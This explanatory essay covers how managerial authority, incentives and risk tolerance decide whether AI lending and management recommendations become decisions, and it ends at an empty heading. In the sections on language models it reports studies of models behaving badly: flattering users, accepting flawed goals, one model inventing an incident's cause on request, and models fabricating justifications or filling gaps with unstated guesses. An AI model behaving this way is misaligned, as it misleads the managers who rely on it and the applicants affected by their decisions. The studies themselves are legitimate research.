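# How managerial authority and risk tolerance decide whether AI recommendations become organisational decisions

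## How does an AI recommendation become an organisational decision?

Many organisations use AI systems to advise on choices that people used to make alone. Banks use them to score loan applicants, hospitals to flag scans that may show a bleed, and employers to rank candidates and fill shifts. Some are predictive models, which estimate one quantity from past records. Others are large language models, which produce text and can draft a whole case for or against a proposal. The output of either kind has an effect only if somebody acts on it or the organisation has arranged for it to take effect automatically.

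When a bakery owner asks a bank for a loan to buy a second oven, the bank's AI system might advise refusal. That advice is part of a five-step process: the system produces an output, someone interprets it, someone with authority approves a course of action, the bank acts, and the result informs later cases. At every step, people can change the recommendation, stop it or let it through with little scrutiny.

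### Output

The raw output is usually only a *prediction*, such as a 30% chance that the bakery will default. It takes a rule to turn that into a *recommendation*, which favours one course of action, here refusal. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple rule for consumer credit. The model labels each applicant high risk or low risk, whichever is more likely, and the bank refuses those labelled high risk, which amounts to a cut-off at 50%.

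A bank can choose a cut-off other than 50%. Suppose it earns 15 on every 100 it lends to a borrower who repays, and loses 60 on every 100 it lends to one who defaults. If the probability of default is p, it expects to gain 15(1 − p) − 60p, which is positive only when p is below 20%. With a 20% cut-off, the system advises refusing the bakery's loan, even though the same prediction led to approval under the 50% rule. Whoever sets the cut-off therefore changes many recommendations before any loan officer sees them.

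The bank can also control which outputs its officers see. Sargeant and colleagues compare two designs for doubtful cases, both of which measure the model's uncertainty by its entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the predicted probability is 0% or 100%, and it peaks at 1 bit when the probability is 50%. The bakery's 30% gives 0.88 bits, and an applicant at 5% gives 0.29. If the bank sets a limit of 0.8, the bakery's case exceeds it. Under *selective abstention*, the software then withholds the prediction and the officer decides unaided. Under *selective friction*, the officer sees the prediction with a yellow warning flag. Patchy credit records produce uncertain predictions more often for some groups than for others, so neither design is neutral. Abstention sends applicants from those groups to slower manual review more often. Sargeant and colleagues make a legal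 and conceptual argument about a hypothetical model and did not test it on working lenders.

### Interpretation

The officer now has to judge how much to trust the advice. A lender can err by lending to someone who later defaults or by turning away someone who would have repaid. Rejecting the bakery, as the system recommends, risks only the second error.

That judgement depends partly on how much of the system's reasoning the officer can see. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) is an interview with Tian Lu, who ran a field experiment with loan evaluators and an algorithm that was already highly accurate. He varied whether the evaluators could see the main factors behind its advice. Those who could see them did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases in which to disagree, mainly those where the factors seemed to contradict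 one another. An officer who sees only "refuse" cannot tell that the system has counted the bakery's new shop both as a sign of growth and as a sign of strain.

### Authorisation

An *organisational decision* commits the organisation's money, staff or legal position, whoever or whatever proposed it. An AI recommendation becomes one when somebody with *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide, approves it. Economists who model authority have stressed that the person with this right can lack *real authority*, which is effective control over what the organisation decides. An officer who signs whatever the system advises keeps formal authority but has given up most real authority.

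*Discretion* is the officer's freedom to depart from the recommendation without breaking a rule. An *override* is a decision that departs from it, and *adherence* is the share of recommendations that staff follow.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) documents this step at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company's AI system is mainly a predictive model, with language and image models for some of the inputs, and it uses more than 20,000 variables. It produces a report recommending approval or denial, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application, makes the final decision and files it.

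Loan officers there often override the system's advice. In 2024, the system had recommended denial for 61% of the loans they approved. This figure covers only approved loans, so it does not show how often officers followed the advice across all applications. Overrides also changed the loan terms. On average, the system suggested lending 126,947 yuan at 18.15% interest over about 17 months, while the officers lent 161,846 yuan at 14.51% over about 25 months.

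In other cases, the organisation almost always follows the recommendation. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the case of a woman whom a lender had refused a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads a bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that when a score plays such a determining role, producing it already counts as a decision under EU data protection law. Otherwise, the agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not know how the agency arrived at it.

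A bank can also use *delegation*, which means letting an AI system's output take effect without a person deciding each case. The Chinese lender did this from 2021 until mid-2023.

### Action

Once the bank has refused, someone has to explain the decision to the bakery's owner. *Accountability* means having to answer for a decision and bear the consequences if it goes wrong. It does not always fall on the person who had the real authority.

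The refusal can still be reversed at this point. Under the EU's new consumer credit directive, according to the European Parliament's summary, a consumer can demand human intervention from the lender whenever the credit check involves automated processing. Member states must apply the directive from 20 November 2026, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023). The directive protects consumers, so it would help the baker with a loan for a family car but probably not with one for the oven.

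Approvals are also open-ended. At the Chinese lender, an approval opens a line of credit. Clients draw on it four times on average, and they decide how much of the money is at stake at any moment.

### Feedback

The results of past decisions influence both the model and the staff. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that decisions made with AI advice become training data for later recommendations. In lending, those data are lopsided, because a bad loan shows up as a default, but repayment records can't show that a bakery the bank refused would have repaid. Occasionally lending when the system advises refusal is one of the few ways a bank can find out whether that advice was wrong.

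Staff get feedback through pay and appraisal. On 1 July 2024 the Chinese lender began explicitly counting the default rate of an officer's loans over the previous 12 months in that officer's evaluation. An officer evaluated this way has a reason to treat the next "deny" recommendation differently from one judged on the number of loans approved.

### Assistant, arbiter or manager

The officer's discretion depends on the position the bank has given the AI system. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, distinguish three positions. The system is an *assistant* when staff evaluate its output and may override it as part of their ordinary work. It is an *arbiter* when its output settles the case and staff have to explain the result. It is a *manager* when the organisation expects staff to follow its output and they need a reason to depart from it.

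The three positions come from interviews with 16 workers in the United States: six doctors, five bank employees and five people the study classes as management, ranging from crew members at a chain to a recruiting director. All had used a decision-support system for at least three months. The study's definition includes machine learning and simple rule-based software, so its findings are not specifically about language models. Each interview took about an hour and a half at the workplace, and the workers demonstrated how they used the system. The researchers sorted the transcripts under 102 codes. A second person coded a subset and agreed closely with the first coder (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). This check did not cover the three positions, which rest on the team's own comparison of the cases.

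The doctors used software as an assistant that flagged anomalies or suggested diagnoses, and they made the final call. The bank employees worked with underwriting systems that acted as arbiters, approving or denying loans, and had to answer for results they had not chosen. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said of her customers. Two branch managers described applicants whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or a medical-insurance problem, but the software gave them few ways to enter such context. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which the worker remains accountable for an outcome after authority over it has moved to the system.

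It is harder to tell whether an AI is acting as an assistant or a manager, since staff can override it in both roles. The test is how much of a burden overriding it places on them. A radiologist who disagrees with the software is doing the job as the profession understands it. For the recruiting director, however, once the system had made its recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

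Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each position in the study corresponds mainly to one field of work. Their interviews therefore cannot separate the effect of the position from that of the profession, and they do not show the same model moving between positions.

The model that put the bakery at 30% could play any of three roles without a change to its code. If the bank tells its officers to weigh the model's advice against what they learn in the meeting, the model is an assistant. If the bank's software sends the refusal automatically and the officer only takes the applicant's call afterwards, it is an arbiter. If officers may still lend against its advice but must justify each such loan to their superiors in writing, it is a manager. Yasseri and colleagues give a similar illustration, in which a system's suggestions for allocating work start as optional and then become defaults that employees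 must justify overriding.

A real experiment comes close to these thought experiments. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that sells credit scores to suppliers who let their customers pay later. A neural network produced the score and a recommended credit line. The researchers randomly gave half of 428 lenders a slider that started at the recommendation and let them raise or lower a customer's credit line. The other half saw the same kind of recommendation but had no slider. Afterwards, the lenders with the slider increased their deviations from the recommended credit lines by 18% more than the others did. Lenders without the slider could still deviate somewhat, so the experiment compares more discretion with less and does not reproduce the three positions exactly. It does show that changing lenders' permissions can alter what they do with a model's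 advice.

### Risk and skipped checks

The Chinese lender shows why an organisation might move its system from one position to another. People decided its loans from 2016 to 2020, then AI alone, then officers with AI advice. It brought people back because Chinese regulators had capped interest rates. The model could no longer offset a risky borrower with a high rate, so it rejected so many applicants that the business struggled to grow. (The company may have altered the model as well over those years, so its history is weaker evidence than the slider experiment on what permissions do by themselves.)

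In other words, the company wanted to take risks that its system was rejecting. *Risk appetite* is the amount and kind of risk an organisation is willing to take to achieve its aims. For example, a bank may want to grow in small-business lending and accept that some of those businesses will fail. *Risk tolerance* is how much risk it will bear in a particular activity, ideally expressed as a measurable limit, such as no more than 4% of those loans defaulting within a year. Where the board has set such limits, staff can use them to decide where the cut-off belongs and which cases need a person.

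Everything that makes human judgement useful in these five steps takes time, and a bank under pressure to grow will be tempted to save that time. A *shortcut* is a check, test, record or piece of training that an organisation skips to gain speed. *Debt* is the problems that shortcuts cause later, and it compounds when existing shortcuts make further ones more harmful or more likely. Suppose the bank stops asking officers to record why they overrode the system, which saves five minutes a loan. A year later, it wants to replace the model but cannot tell which overrides reflected knowledge that the model lacked. A proper comparison would now take months, so the bank skips that too.

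Whether the bakery gets its oven and whether the bank learns anything from the case therefore depend on who is allowed to decide, how much risk the bank accepts, and what harm skipping checks will do it later.

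## How do managers interpret what an AI system tells them?

When the bank's system puts the bakery's risk of default at 30%, the loan officer has to work out what the figure means, compare it with what she already believes, and decide how far to change her mind. Suppose she had put the risk at about 10% after meeting the owner. Researchers often describe how far she moves towards the system's figure as a weight, where 0% means she ignores the system and 100% means she adopts its figure. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) cites earlier studies in which AI advice made up between 25% and 30% of a manager's final decision. With a weight in that range, the officer's estimate rises to 15% or 16%, which is still below the bank's 20% cut-off, so she approves a loan that the system advised refusing.

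In practice, AI outputs are rarely easy to weigh. A manager may not know whether a score is high or low, and may hear about it from a colleague who has paraphrased it.

### What staff pass on

*‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) studied three companies where senior management had moved a decision from specialists to a predictive model. The specialists could not easily overrule the model, an arbiter in Lee and colleagues' terms, but they still had to present its decisions to the people they served.

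| | German bank | Seed company | Consumer goods company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the model decided | Who gets a loan | Which seeds are good enough | Which candidates go to interview |
| Who presented the decision | Loan consultants | Seed sorters | Recruiters |
| Whom they had to convince | Customers | Supply chain managers | Senior managers |
| Fieldwork | 2019–2025, about 31 days of observation | 2021–2023, about 170 days | 2018–2022, about 180 days |

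Each researcher covered one company, watching people at work, reading internal documents and talking to both sides. Together they held at least 139 interviews and informal conversations. They began with separate studies and noticed the common problem only when they discussed their cases, so they did not pick the companies to test a theory.

Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), an article on the same fieldwork, reports that employees rarely shared the system's outputs unchanged. At the bank, the system gave consultants a page of bullet points for each rejection, but the points often made no sense to them. One consultant described an applicant with an above-average income and no debts whom the system had rejected for an "unstable financial situation". The consultants kept the screen turned away and gave customers reasons from their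 own experience, such as a new income threshold because of inflation, whether or not the model had used those reasons. Mayer and colleagues call this *masking*.

In one meeting, a consultant blamed the customer's credit history. The customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, but the consultant insisted there must be an entry he didn't know about. Most customers apply for a loan only once or a few times over several years, and they rarely felt qualified to argue. Some tried another bank. The consultants therefore got little criticism and largely went on masking.

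The seed sorters also began by masking. They had judged seeds by eye and hand for decades, and when a manager asked why the machine had rejected a batch, they would mention colour or size without knowing whether the model had relied on either. But these managers came back, because they needed to know what was wrong with a batch to decide which country to send it to, and "colour" didn't help them. So the sorters studied the machine's images and learned, for example, that uneven chlorophyll levels can mean that some seeds will sprout late. They ran small research projects to compare features of the images with results in the field, and began meeting the managers every week. Mayer and colleagues call this *enhancing*, because the sorters added knowledge that the model's report did not contain.

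The recruiters, by contrast, welcomed the model from the start, because senior managers had never thought much of their judgement and the model looked more objective. They put its personality scores and graphs on their slides and left out their own opinions, which Mayer and colleagues call *showcasing*. This impressed the managers until they tried to use the numbers, and one asked, "So, a personality score of 59, is this good or bad?"

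The recruiters then spent four months redesigning the report with the developers, a practice that the study calls *calibrating*. They wrote a description for each score, chose the groups of high- and low-performing employees that candidates were compared with, and had the report suggest interview questions about each candidate's weak traits. Managers started to rely on it. One manager was unsure about the motivation of a candidate who had divided opinion, but argued for giving her a chance, pointing out that she had the highest AI score.

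Mayer and colleagues explain these differences by two features of the audience. Staff hid the model's output when their audience respected their expertise and displayed it when the audience doubted that expertise. Whether they later changed their approach depended on meeting the same people often enough to hear complaints. This explanation fits all three companies, but the study has only one company for each combination of these features, and none where the audience was sceptical and rarely met the staff. The companies also differed in size, industry and what was at stake, so the explanation is plausible but still needs testing.

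In two of the three companies, the people receiving these accounts were managers. The supply chain managers sometimes got a sorter's guess instead of the model's reason. The senior managers read a report that seemed to come entirely from the AI, although recruiters had decided which employees counted as the benchmark. A manager deciding how much weight to give the AI's advice may therefore be judging a colleague's version of it.

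### Identical advice, different executives

Managers act differently on the same AI advice, even when it is worded identically. *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*, by Meissner and Keding in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment with 140 senior executives in the United States. Each had to decide whether to invest in a new technology that might open up business opportunities, after learning that an AI system for evaluating such opportunities had recommended investing. The executives then said how likely they were to invest, how much money they would commit and what input they wanted from AI.

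Depending on their usual way of making decisions, some executives committed up to 18% more than others. Where one would invest $10 million, another would invest as much as $11.8 million on the same recommendation. Meissner and Keding sort them into three types:

- *Sceptics* want to understand an analysis in detail before they commit themselves, and they do not follow a system that looks to them like a black box. They risk overrating their own judgement.
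- *Interactors* treat the recommendation as one input among several and are willing to act on it.
- *Delegators* largely hand the choice over, which speeds things up and can also serve as protection if the investment fails.

The types correspond to habits that people have without AI. Executives with a rational, step-by-step style were reluctant to give up control, while those who tend to put off decisions were happy to let the system decide.

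All 140 executives received the recommendation, so the experiment does not show how much each would have invested without it. An executive who likes new technology would invest more in either case and would look like someone who trusts AI. The choice was also hypothetical and had no right answer, so the 18% measures disagreement and not error. The article seems to date from around 2021, before language models were common in offices. The executives received only a recommendation, which they could not question.

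Meissner and Keding advise companies to ask a colleague from outside the decision to point out problems, and to present the AI as something like an additional team member instead of an unquestionable authority. A more recent experiment makes the second suggestion look risky. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a study of more than 1,200 managers, participants found 18% fewer errors when the researchers framed the AI as an employee. Perhaps people check a colleague's work less closely than a tool's output. Calling the AI a "team member" with no special standing may not have the same effect as calling it an "employee", but a company that wants managers to look for mistakes has some reason to avoid both terms.

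Managers' accounts of how they handle AI advice are more reassuring. In *Dancing with the algorithm*, Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis analysed written answers from 122 senior professionals at large Italian organisations, whose systems ranged from forecasting models to language models. Respondents described comparing the system's suggestions with earlier outcomes and expert opinion, and limiting the questions it could address. One wrote that "sometimes we ignore its suggestions" because they are "misaligned", not because they are wrong. Some kept "why-not logs" recording how they had reframed or resisted a suggestion.

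The managers were describing their own behaviour, and few people say that they approve recommendations without checking them. Fewer than one in ten of the 1,256 top managers the researchers invited gave usable answers, and 88% of those who did had advanced experience with AI. The researchers found no sign that the people who didn't reply were different, but a statistical comparison of that kind can't easily detect a difference in how carefully people read AI output.

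### Stated trust

*Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports on an August 2026 survey by Charter, a workplace research and media company. The 5,002 respondents were US office workers who used AI at work and belonged to organisations with at least 100 employees. The share who said they trusted AI more than their own judgement was 32.8% among the 503 executives, 34.8% among the 1,547 managers and 16.3% among the 2,952 individual contributors (employees who don't manage staff).

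The two-point gap between executives and managers means little, because a random sample of 503 people has a margin of error of about four points either way. The gap between both groups and everyone else is far too large to be explained by sampling error. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, thinks that executives are under pressure to answer many questions quickly, and that AI lets them look very smart very fast.

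He also says that AI is good at the executive summary and less good at the specific problem an individual contributor faces. If so, a more innocent explanation may be that executives trust AI more because they ask it easier questions. They may also notice fewer of its mistakes, since other people have to turn the summary into a working product. The survey can't separate these possibilities.

Another limitation, as Peck points out, is that the survey measures self-reported trust and not whether executives follow AI advice in consequential decisions. Someone who tells a pollster that AI has better judgement may still give its advice a quarter of the weight when deciding whether to approve a loan.

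### What language models add

The bank's predictive model gives the loan officer a number. If she asks a language model about the bakery, she gets several paragraphs of reasons in reply to whatever she typed. The reasons are easier to understand than a score of 59, but they can also mislead her in ways that a score can't.

Fluent, detailed answers may make people overconfident. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to look at recent share prices of the chip-maker Nvidia and predict the price a month later. Half could then put questions to ChatGPT, and the other half could discuss the share with their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts became less accurate. The people who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts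 improved. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's authoritative tone and level of detail reassured its users, who had no sceptical colleague to correct them.

All the forecasts in that experiment concerned one company's share price, Nvidia's. If the price had risen more steeply, the optimistic forecasts might have been more accurate, so the experiment is weak evidence that ChatGPT makes forecasts worse in general. The rise in confidence is the more useful result because it doesn't depend on what the share price did afterwards. However, the experiment only compared using ChatGPT with talking to people, and had no third group that thought the question over alone.

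An older experiment shows more clearly that the effect depends on the task. BCG's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Gen AI* describes tests of GPT-4 in 2023. Around 90% of participants did better on creative ideas when they used it. On a business problem beyond the model's ability, many took its misleading output at face value, and those who used it did 23% worse than those who worked without it. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4, so the 23% figure is only of historical interest. But a manager still has to guess which of her questions are beyond the current model, because she can't tell from how confident an answer sounds.

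The answer also depends on what the manager puts in the question. Ozturk Birim and colleagues wrote 30 management scenarios, each containing three of four types of ambiguity: missing facts, vague terms such as "highly effective", conflicting goals, and phrases with two readings. (For example, "all new and underperforming channels" could mean channels that are both new and underperforming, or all channels that are either.) They asked four language models to identify the three types in each scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95.6% right, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 92.2%, GPT-5.1 87.8% and DeepSeek 3.2 Chat 83.3%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that picked three of the four types at random would be right 75% of the time.

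Three management academics answered Gemini's clarifying questions. Gemini then recommended a course of action for three versions of each scenario, with all three ambiguities, one, or none. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the recommendations from 1 to 5. The average score for keeping to the task's constraints rose from 3.15 with all the ambiguities to 4.53 with none. Some of that gain was almost inevitable, because a model is unlikely to keep to a constraint it hasn't been given.

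More worryingly, the grades for how actionable Gemini's advice was did not differ statistically between answers based on facts and answers that filled gaps with guesses. In one scenario, a company had to decide how to launch an AI companion to which test users were becoming attached. Its constitution banned features that create dependency, an investor demanded maximum daily use, and the outcome of a coming safety summit was unknown. Gemini recommended usage limits and warnings both before and after the academics settled these points. Its first answer relied on the summit's "likely outcomes", although it had no information about them. A manager reading that answer would have found a clear recommendation and a plan for carrying it out, but little to suggest that she should check anything.

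Managers may also judge AI answers leniently. To check Claude's grading, Ozturk Birim and colleagues had 16 practising managers rate ten of the scenarios. The managers' ratings averaged 4.58, compared with Claude's 3.53. For keeping to constraints, the managers gave 4.66 and Claude gave 3.20. The managers and Claude largely agreed on which answers were better (a rank correlation of 0.715, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the managers agreed much less with one another (0.158 on average). Ten scenarios are too few to determine whether the managers were lenient or Claude was harsh.

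### Agreement with the user

Language models also tend towards *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to prefer answers that confirm what they already believe.

Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested this by adding a flawed instruction to three of their scenarios:

- **A poorly chosen goal.** A product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide had to achieve "broad market adoption", defined as 100 users in the first month. GPT-5.1, Gemini and DeepSeek all accepted this, and only Claude objected.
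- **An impossible goal.** A company wanted to move half its bottle customers to tubes while keeping bottle sales at 100%. Gemini and Claude challenged the order. GPT-5.1 noticed the problem but tried to redefine the goals so that it could comply, and DeepSeek went along with it.
- **An unethical order.** A manager wanted the model to invent the cause of an incident to meet a customer's deadline. DeepSeek complied and the other three refused.

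Of the 12 responses, five accepted the flaw, one challenged it weakly and six challenged it outright. The experiment used only one scenario for each kind of flaw, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, so the results don't show which company's model to buy. It also tested only models, so it can't show how many managers would have noticed the problem themselves.

Still, the models were most compliant where the flaw was mildest. A manager who has set a silly target would benefit most from an adviser who objected, because she may not realise her mistake, whereas a manager who orders a fabricated report presumably knows what she is doing.

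Sycophancy also distorts how managers weigh advice. If the loan officer writes that she thinks the bakery is a good risk and asks whether the model agrees, it may repeat her own 10% estimate. Her estimate then stays at 10% however much weight she gives the answer, but she believes she has a second opinion.

### Whether explanations help

An obvious remedy is to explain the system's advice to managers. The best evidence for this is Tian Lu's field experiment, in which loan evaluators who saw the main factors behind an algorithm's advice made better choices about when to disagree with it. Some managers also will not act without an explanation. One of Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis's respondents would not accept an AI-assisted choice without being able to explain its "ethical logic". Meissner and Keding expect sceptics to become more open to good advice if they learn which data and parameters it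 is based on.

The three companies in Mayer and colleagues' study had explanations from the beginning, but these mostly confused people. The bank's bullet points and the recruiters' graphs only approximated the models' reasoning. "I have no clue why these traits were chosen," one recruiter said about a word cloud meant to explain why a candidate was selected. Explanations began to help when staff adapted them to what the managers needed to know.

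The explanations helped managers understand the decisions better and accept them more readily, but Mayer and colleagues did not test whether the decisions were right. A well-made explanation of a bad decision could have had the same effect. At the seed company, managers used the sorters' explanations to reject buyers' complaints and refuse refunds, which was fair only if the sorters had read the images correctly.

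When a language model explains its answer, the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached that answer. Ozturk Birim and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and others in which models made up justifications for conclusions that the user had suggested. A loan officer who asks for an explanation therefore needs to check it as well as the answer.

An explanation is most useful when the manager can compare it with what she already knows. If the officer learns that the system counted the bakery's new shop as a sign of strain, she can ask the owner how the shop is doing. A vaguer explanation, such as an unstable "financial situation", leaves her with little to do except repeat the phrase to the owner.

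To find out which kind of explanation a company has, researchers would have to show managers good and bad recommendations, with and without the explanation, and count how often they followed each. A helpful explanation would make them follow more of the good ones and fewer of the bad. Lu's experiment comes closest, but his algorithm was highly accurate, so the evaluators had few bad recommendations to catch.

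## Who should have the final say?

A loan officer needs time to check an AI system's explanation against what she knows, and few banks would pay for that on every application. The bank therefore has to settle which decisions she makes, which the AI system makes, and whose choice stands when they disagree. Economists studied a version of this problem in the 1990s, with a human subordinate in place of the AI system.

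### Authority without information

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior and a subordinate who must choose one of several projects that look alike at first. Either can investigate the projects, which takes effort. Some projects are so bad that neither would want to pick one blindly. The superior can always overrule the subordinate, and if she has investigated, she picks the project she prefers. If she hasn't, she does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, because it benefits her on average. The subordinate then has real authority, although the superior keeps formal authority.

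Let the best project be worth 1 to the superior and the subordinate's favourite be worth α, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more their interests agree. If she learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate learns it with probability e, her expected payoff before the cost of investigating is

E + (1 − E)eα

If an AI system takes the subordinate's place and has a recommendation for every file, e = 1. A manager who receives 1,000 files a month might study 20% of them and sign the rest unread. She has formal authority over all 1,000 but real authority over only the 200 she studies, and the system has real authority over the other 800. If its recommendations are worth 90% of the best choice on average, her payoff is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. She gets 92% of the value of checking everything for a fifth of the reading, so signing unread files can be sensible.

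The share of AI recommendations a manager follows doesn't show how much real authority she has kept. A manager who follows 95% of them may have studied every file and agreed with nearly every recommendation. But studying the files doesn't guarantee that she controls the decisions. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system can gain real authority by choosing which options to present and how to frame the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off. If a manager reads only a language model's summary of the bakery's application, she is relying on the model's choice of what to include.

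Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both shift real authority towards the subordinate. A superior with many subordinates has less time for each, and one who must decide quickly stops checking sooner. It is unclear how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish that limit.

In the 1997 model, though, overload also gives a subordinate a reason to work harder, because a busy superior is less likely to overrule his proposals. A predictive model runs the same calculation whether or not anyone overrules it, so the bank saves the manager's time but gains no extra effort.

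A middle course, which Aghion and Tirole call *contingent delegation*, lets the subordinate act without prior approval and the superior reverse the action afterwards at a cost. Suppose the bank's system sends out small loans automatically and cancelling one costs 500. A manager who later finds a mistake that would lose the bank 200 will let the loan stand, but she will cancel it if the loss would be 5,000.

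### Why a bank might overrule the better adviser

Initiative matters again once a person is the subordinate. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) give the superior an AI system that investigates on her behalf, alongside a human employee whose interests differ somewhat from hers. With a bank as the superior and a loan officer as the employee, events run as follows:

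1. The bank announces whether the officer or the system has the final say.
2. The officer decides how hard to investigate. Effort e gives her a probability e of learning what every option is worth.
3. The system learns the same thing with probability E, at no extra cost. Whichever of the two lacks the final say reports findings that the other can verify.
4. The one with the final say chooses.

When the system has the answer, it picks the bank's favourite option, worth 1 to the bank. The officer picks her own favourite, which is worth α to the bank. Her favourite is worth 1 to her, and the bank's is worth only β. If neither has learned anything, nothing happens and everyone gets 0. The bank's expected payoff is therefore

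- E + (1 − E)eα if the system has the final say
- eα + (1 − e)E if the officer has it.

The officer's effort depends on whether the bank gives the final say to her or to the system. If the system decides, her work matters only when the system has found nothing, so an extra unit of effort is worth 1 − E to her. If she decides, her work also lets her avoid the system's choice, so the extra unit is worth 1 − Eβ. This is at least as much, because β is never above 1, so she works at least as hard when she has the final say. Athey and colleagues describe the temptation to slacken when the system decides as falling "asleep at the wheel".

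Suppose that α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and the system finds the answer half the time. Effort e reduces the officer's payoff by e²/2, a form that Athey and colleagues also use, so her best effort equals the value to her of an extra unit. If the system decides, her effort is 0.5 and the bank gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.725. If she decides, her effort is 0.9 and the bank gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. The bank does better with the officer in charge, even though only the system's choices suit it perfectly.

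The advantage of letting the officer decide comes entirely from her extra effort. If her effort were 0.5 whoever was in charge, the bank would get only 0.70 by letting her decide, and it should prefer the system.

The same reasoning can make a better system a bad investment, because the officer works less as the system improves:

| How often the system finds the answer | Officer's effort if the system decides | Bank's payoff | Officer's effort if she decides | Bank's payoff |
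| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 1.00 | 0.900 | 1.00 | 0.900 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.90 | 0.860 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.836 | 0.84 | 0.884 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.952 | 0.81 | 0.910 |

With these numbers, a system with the final say is worse than no system unless it succeeds at least about 89% of the time. At 95%, the bank should install it and let it decide. However, the officer in this example is unusually reliable, since without a system she investigates so thoroughly that she never fails. A bank with ordinary loan officers would lose less by installing a mediocre system.

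Athey and colleagues sort AI systems into four types, according to who has the final say and whether the organisation gains from making the system better:

| | System has the final say | Person has the final say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A better system pays | Replacement AI | Augmentation AI |
| A worse system pays | Unreliable AI | Antagonistic AI |

Antagonistic AI makes recommendations that are biased in a direction the employee particularly dislikes, so she investigates to avoid them. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, gives Athey's example of hiring managers who prefer people like themselves. A system trained to be free of that bias would annoy them, and they might read every application to find arguments for their favourites. The managers would work hard but still be biased. Letting the system overrule them would make the choices fairer but leave the managers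 little reason to read the applications.

### What the result depends on

Several assumptions produce these results, and some are a poor fit for a bank.

In the basic model by Athey and colleagues, an unreliable system sometimes gives no recommendation but is never wrong. A 50% system, for example, identifies the best option half the time and reports nothing otherwise. Real credit models produce a score for every applicant, including those whose risk they estimate wrongly. Athey and colleagues add a version in which the system sometimes recommends a worse option, but the loan officer still knows how capable the system is. An officer who overrated a faulty system would put in less effort, and the bank would not get good decisions in return.

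The bank must also be able to keep a promise to give the officer the final say. If it reverses her whenever the system disagrees, she will soon stop investigating. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top and any delegation is informal. If so, the officer can count on having the final say only to the extent that the bank has a reputation for letting her decisions stand.

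Most importantly, the only thing that motivates the officer in this model is getting her own way. In reality, the bank could pay her to be careful. The difficulty is how much it would have to pay. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives a simple condition for when a person who trusts an AI system accepts its advice:

P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − λ/(γ + β)

λ is the effort of thinking the case through, γ is the reward for a correct decision and β is the penalty for a wrong one (a different β from the one above). If λ is 2 and γ and β are both 10, the officer defers to the system unless she is more than 10 percentage points more accurate. If she is right 88% of the time, she would still accept the advice of a system that is right 80% of the time.

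Rewarding officers for accuracy gets more expensive as the system improves, because their care makes a difference only when the system is wrong. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) demonstrates this problem. Suppose effort e catches a share e of the system's errors, effort again costs e²/2, and the bank pays R for each correct decision. If the system errs with probability p, the officer's best effort is Rp. To get an effort of 0.5, the bank must pay 5 per correct decision when the system errs in 10% of cases and 50 when it errs in 1%. The paper proves that no payment rule based only on observed accuracy avoids this problem. Ordinary spot checks don't avoid it either, because an officer who copies a good system passes nearly all of them.

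Yin and colleagues' remedy is for the organisation to deliberately show the employee a wrong AI output in a small share of cases and pay her a bonus if she catches it. If the bank did this in 5% of files with a bonus of 10, her effort would be 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 however good the system was, at an average cost of 0.25 per file. The bank could then keep her attentive without making its system worse. They developed the scheme mainly for people who label data, and it works only if workers can't recognise the planted errors. Before paying out a loan, a lender would also have to intercept any planted recommendation that the officer missed.

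### Recruiters and a better algorithm

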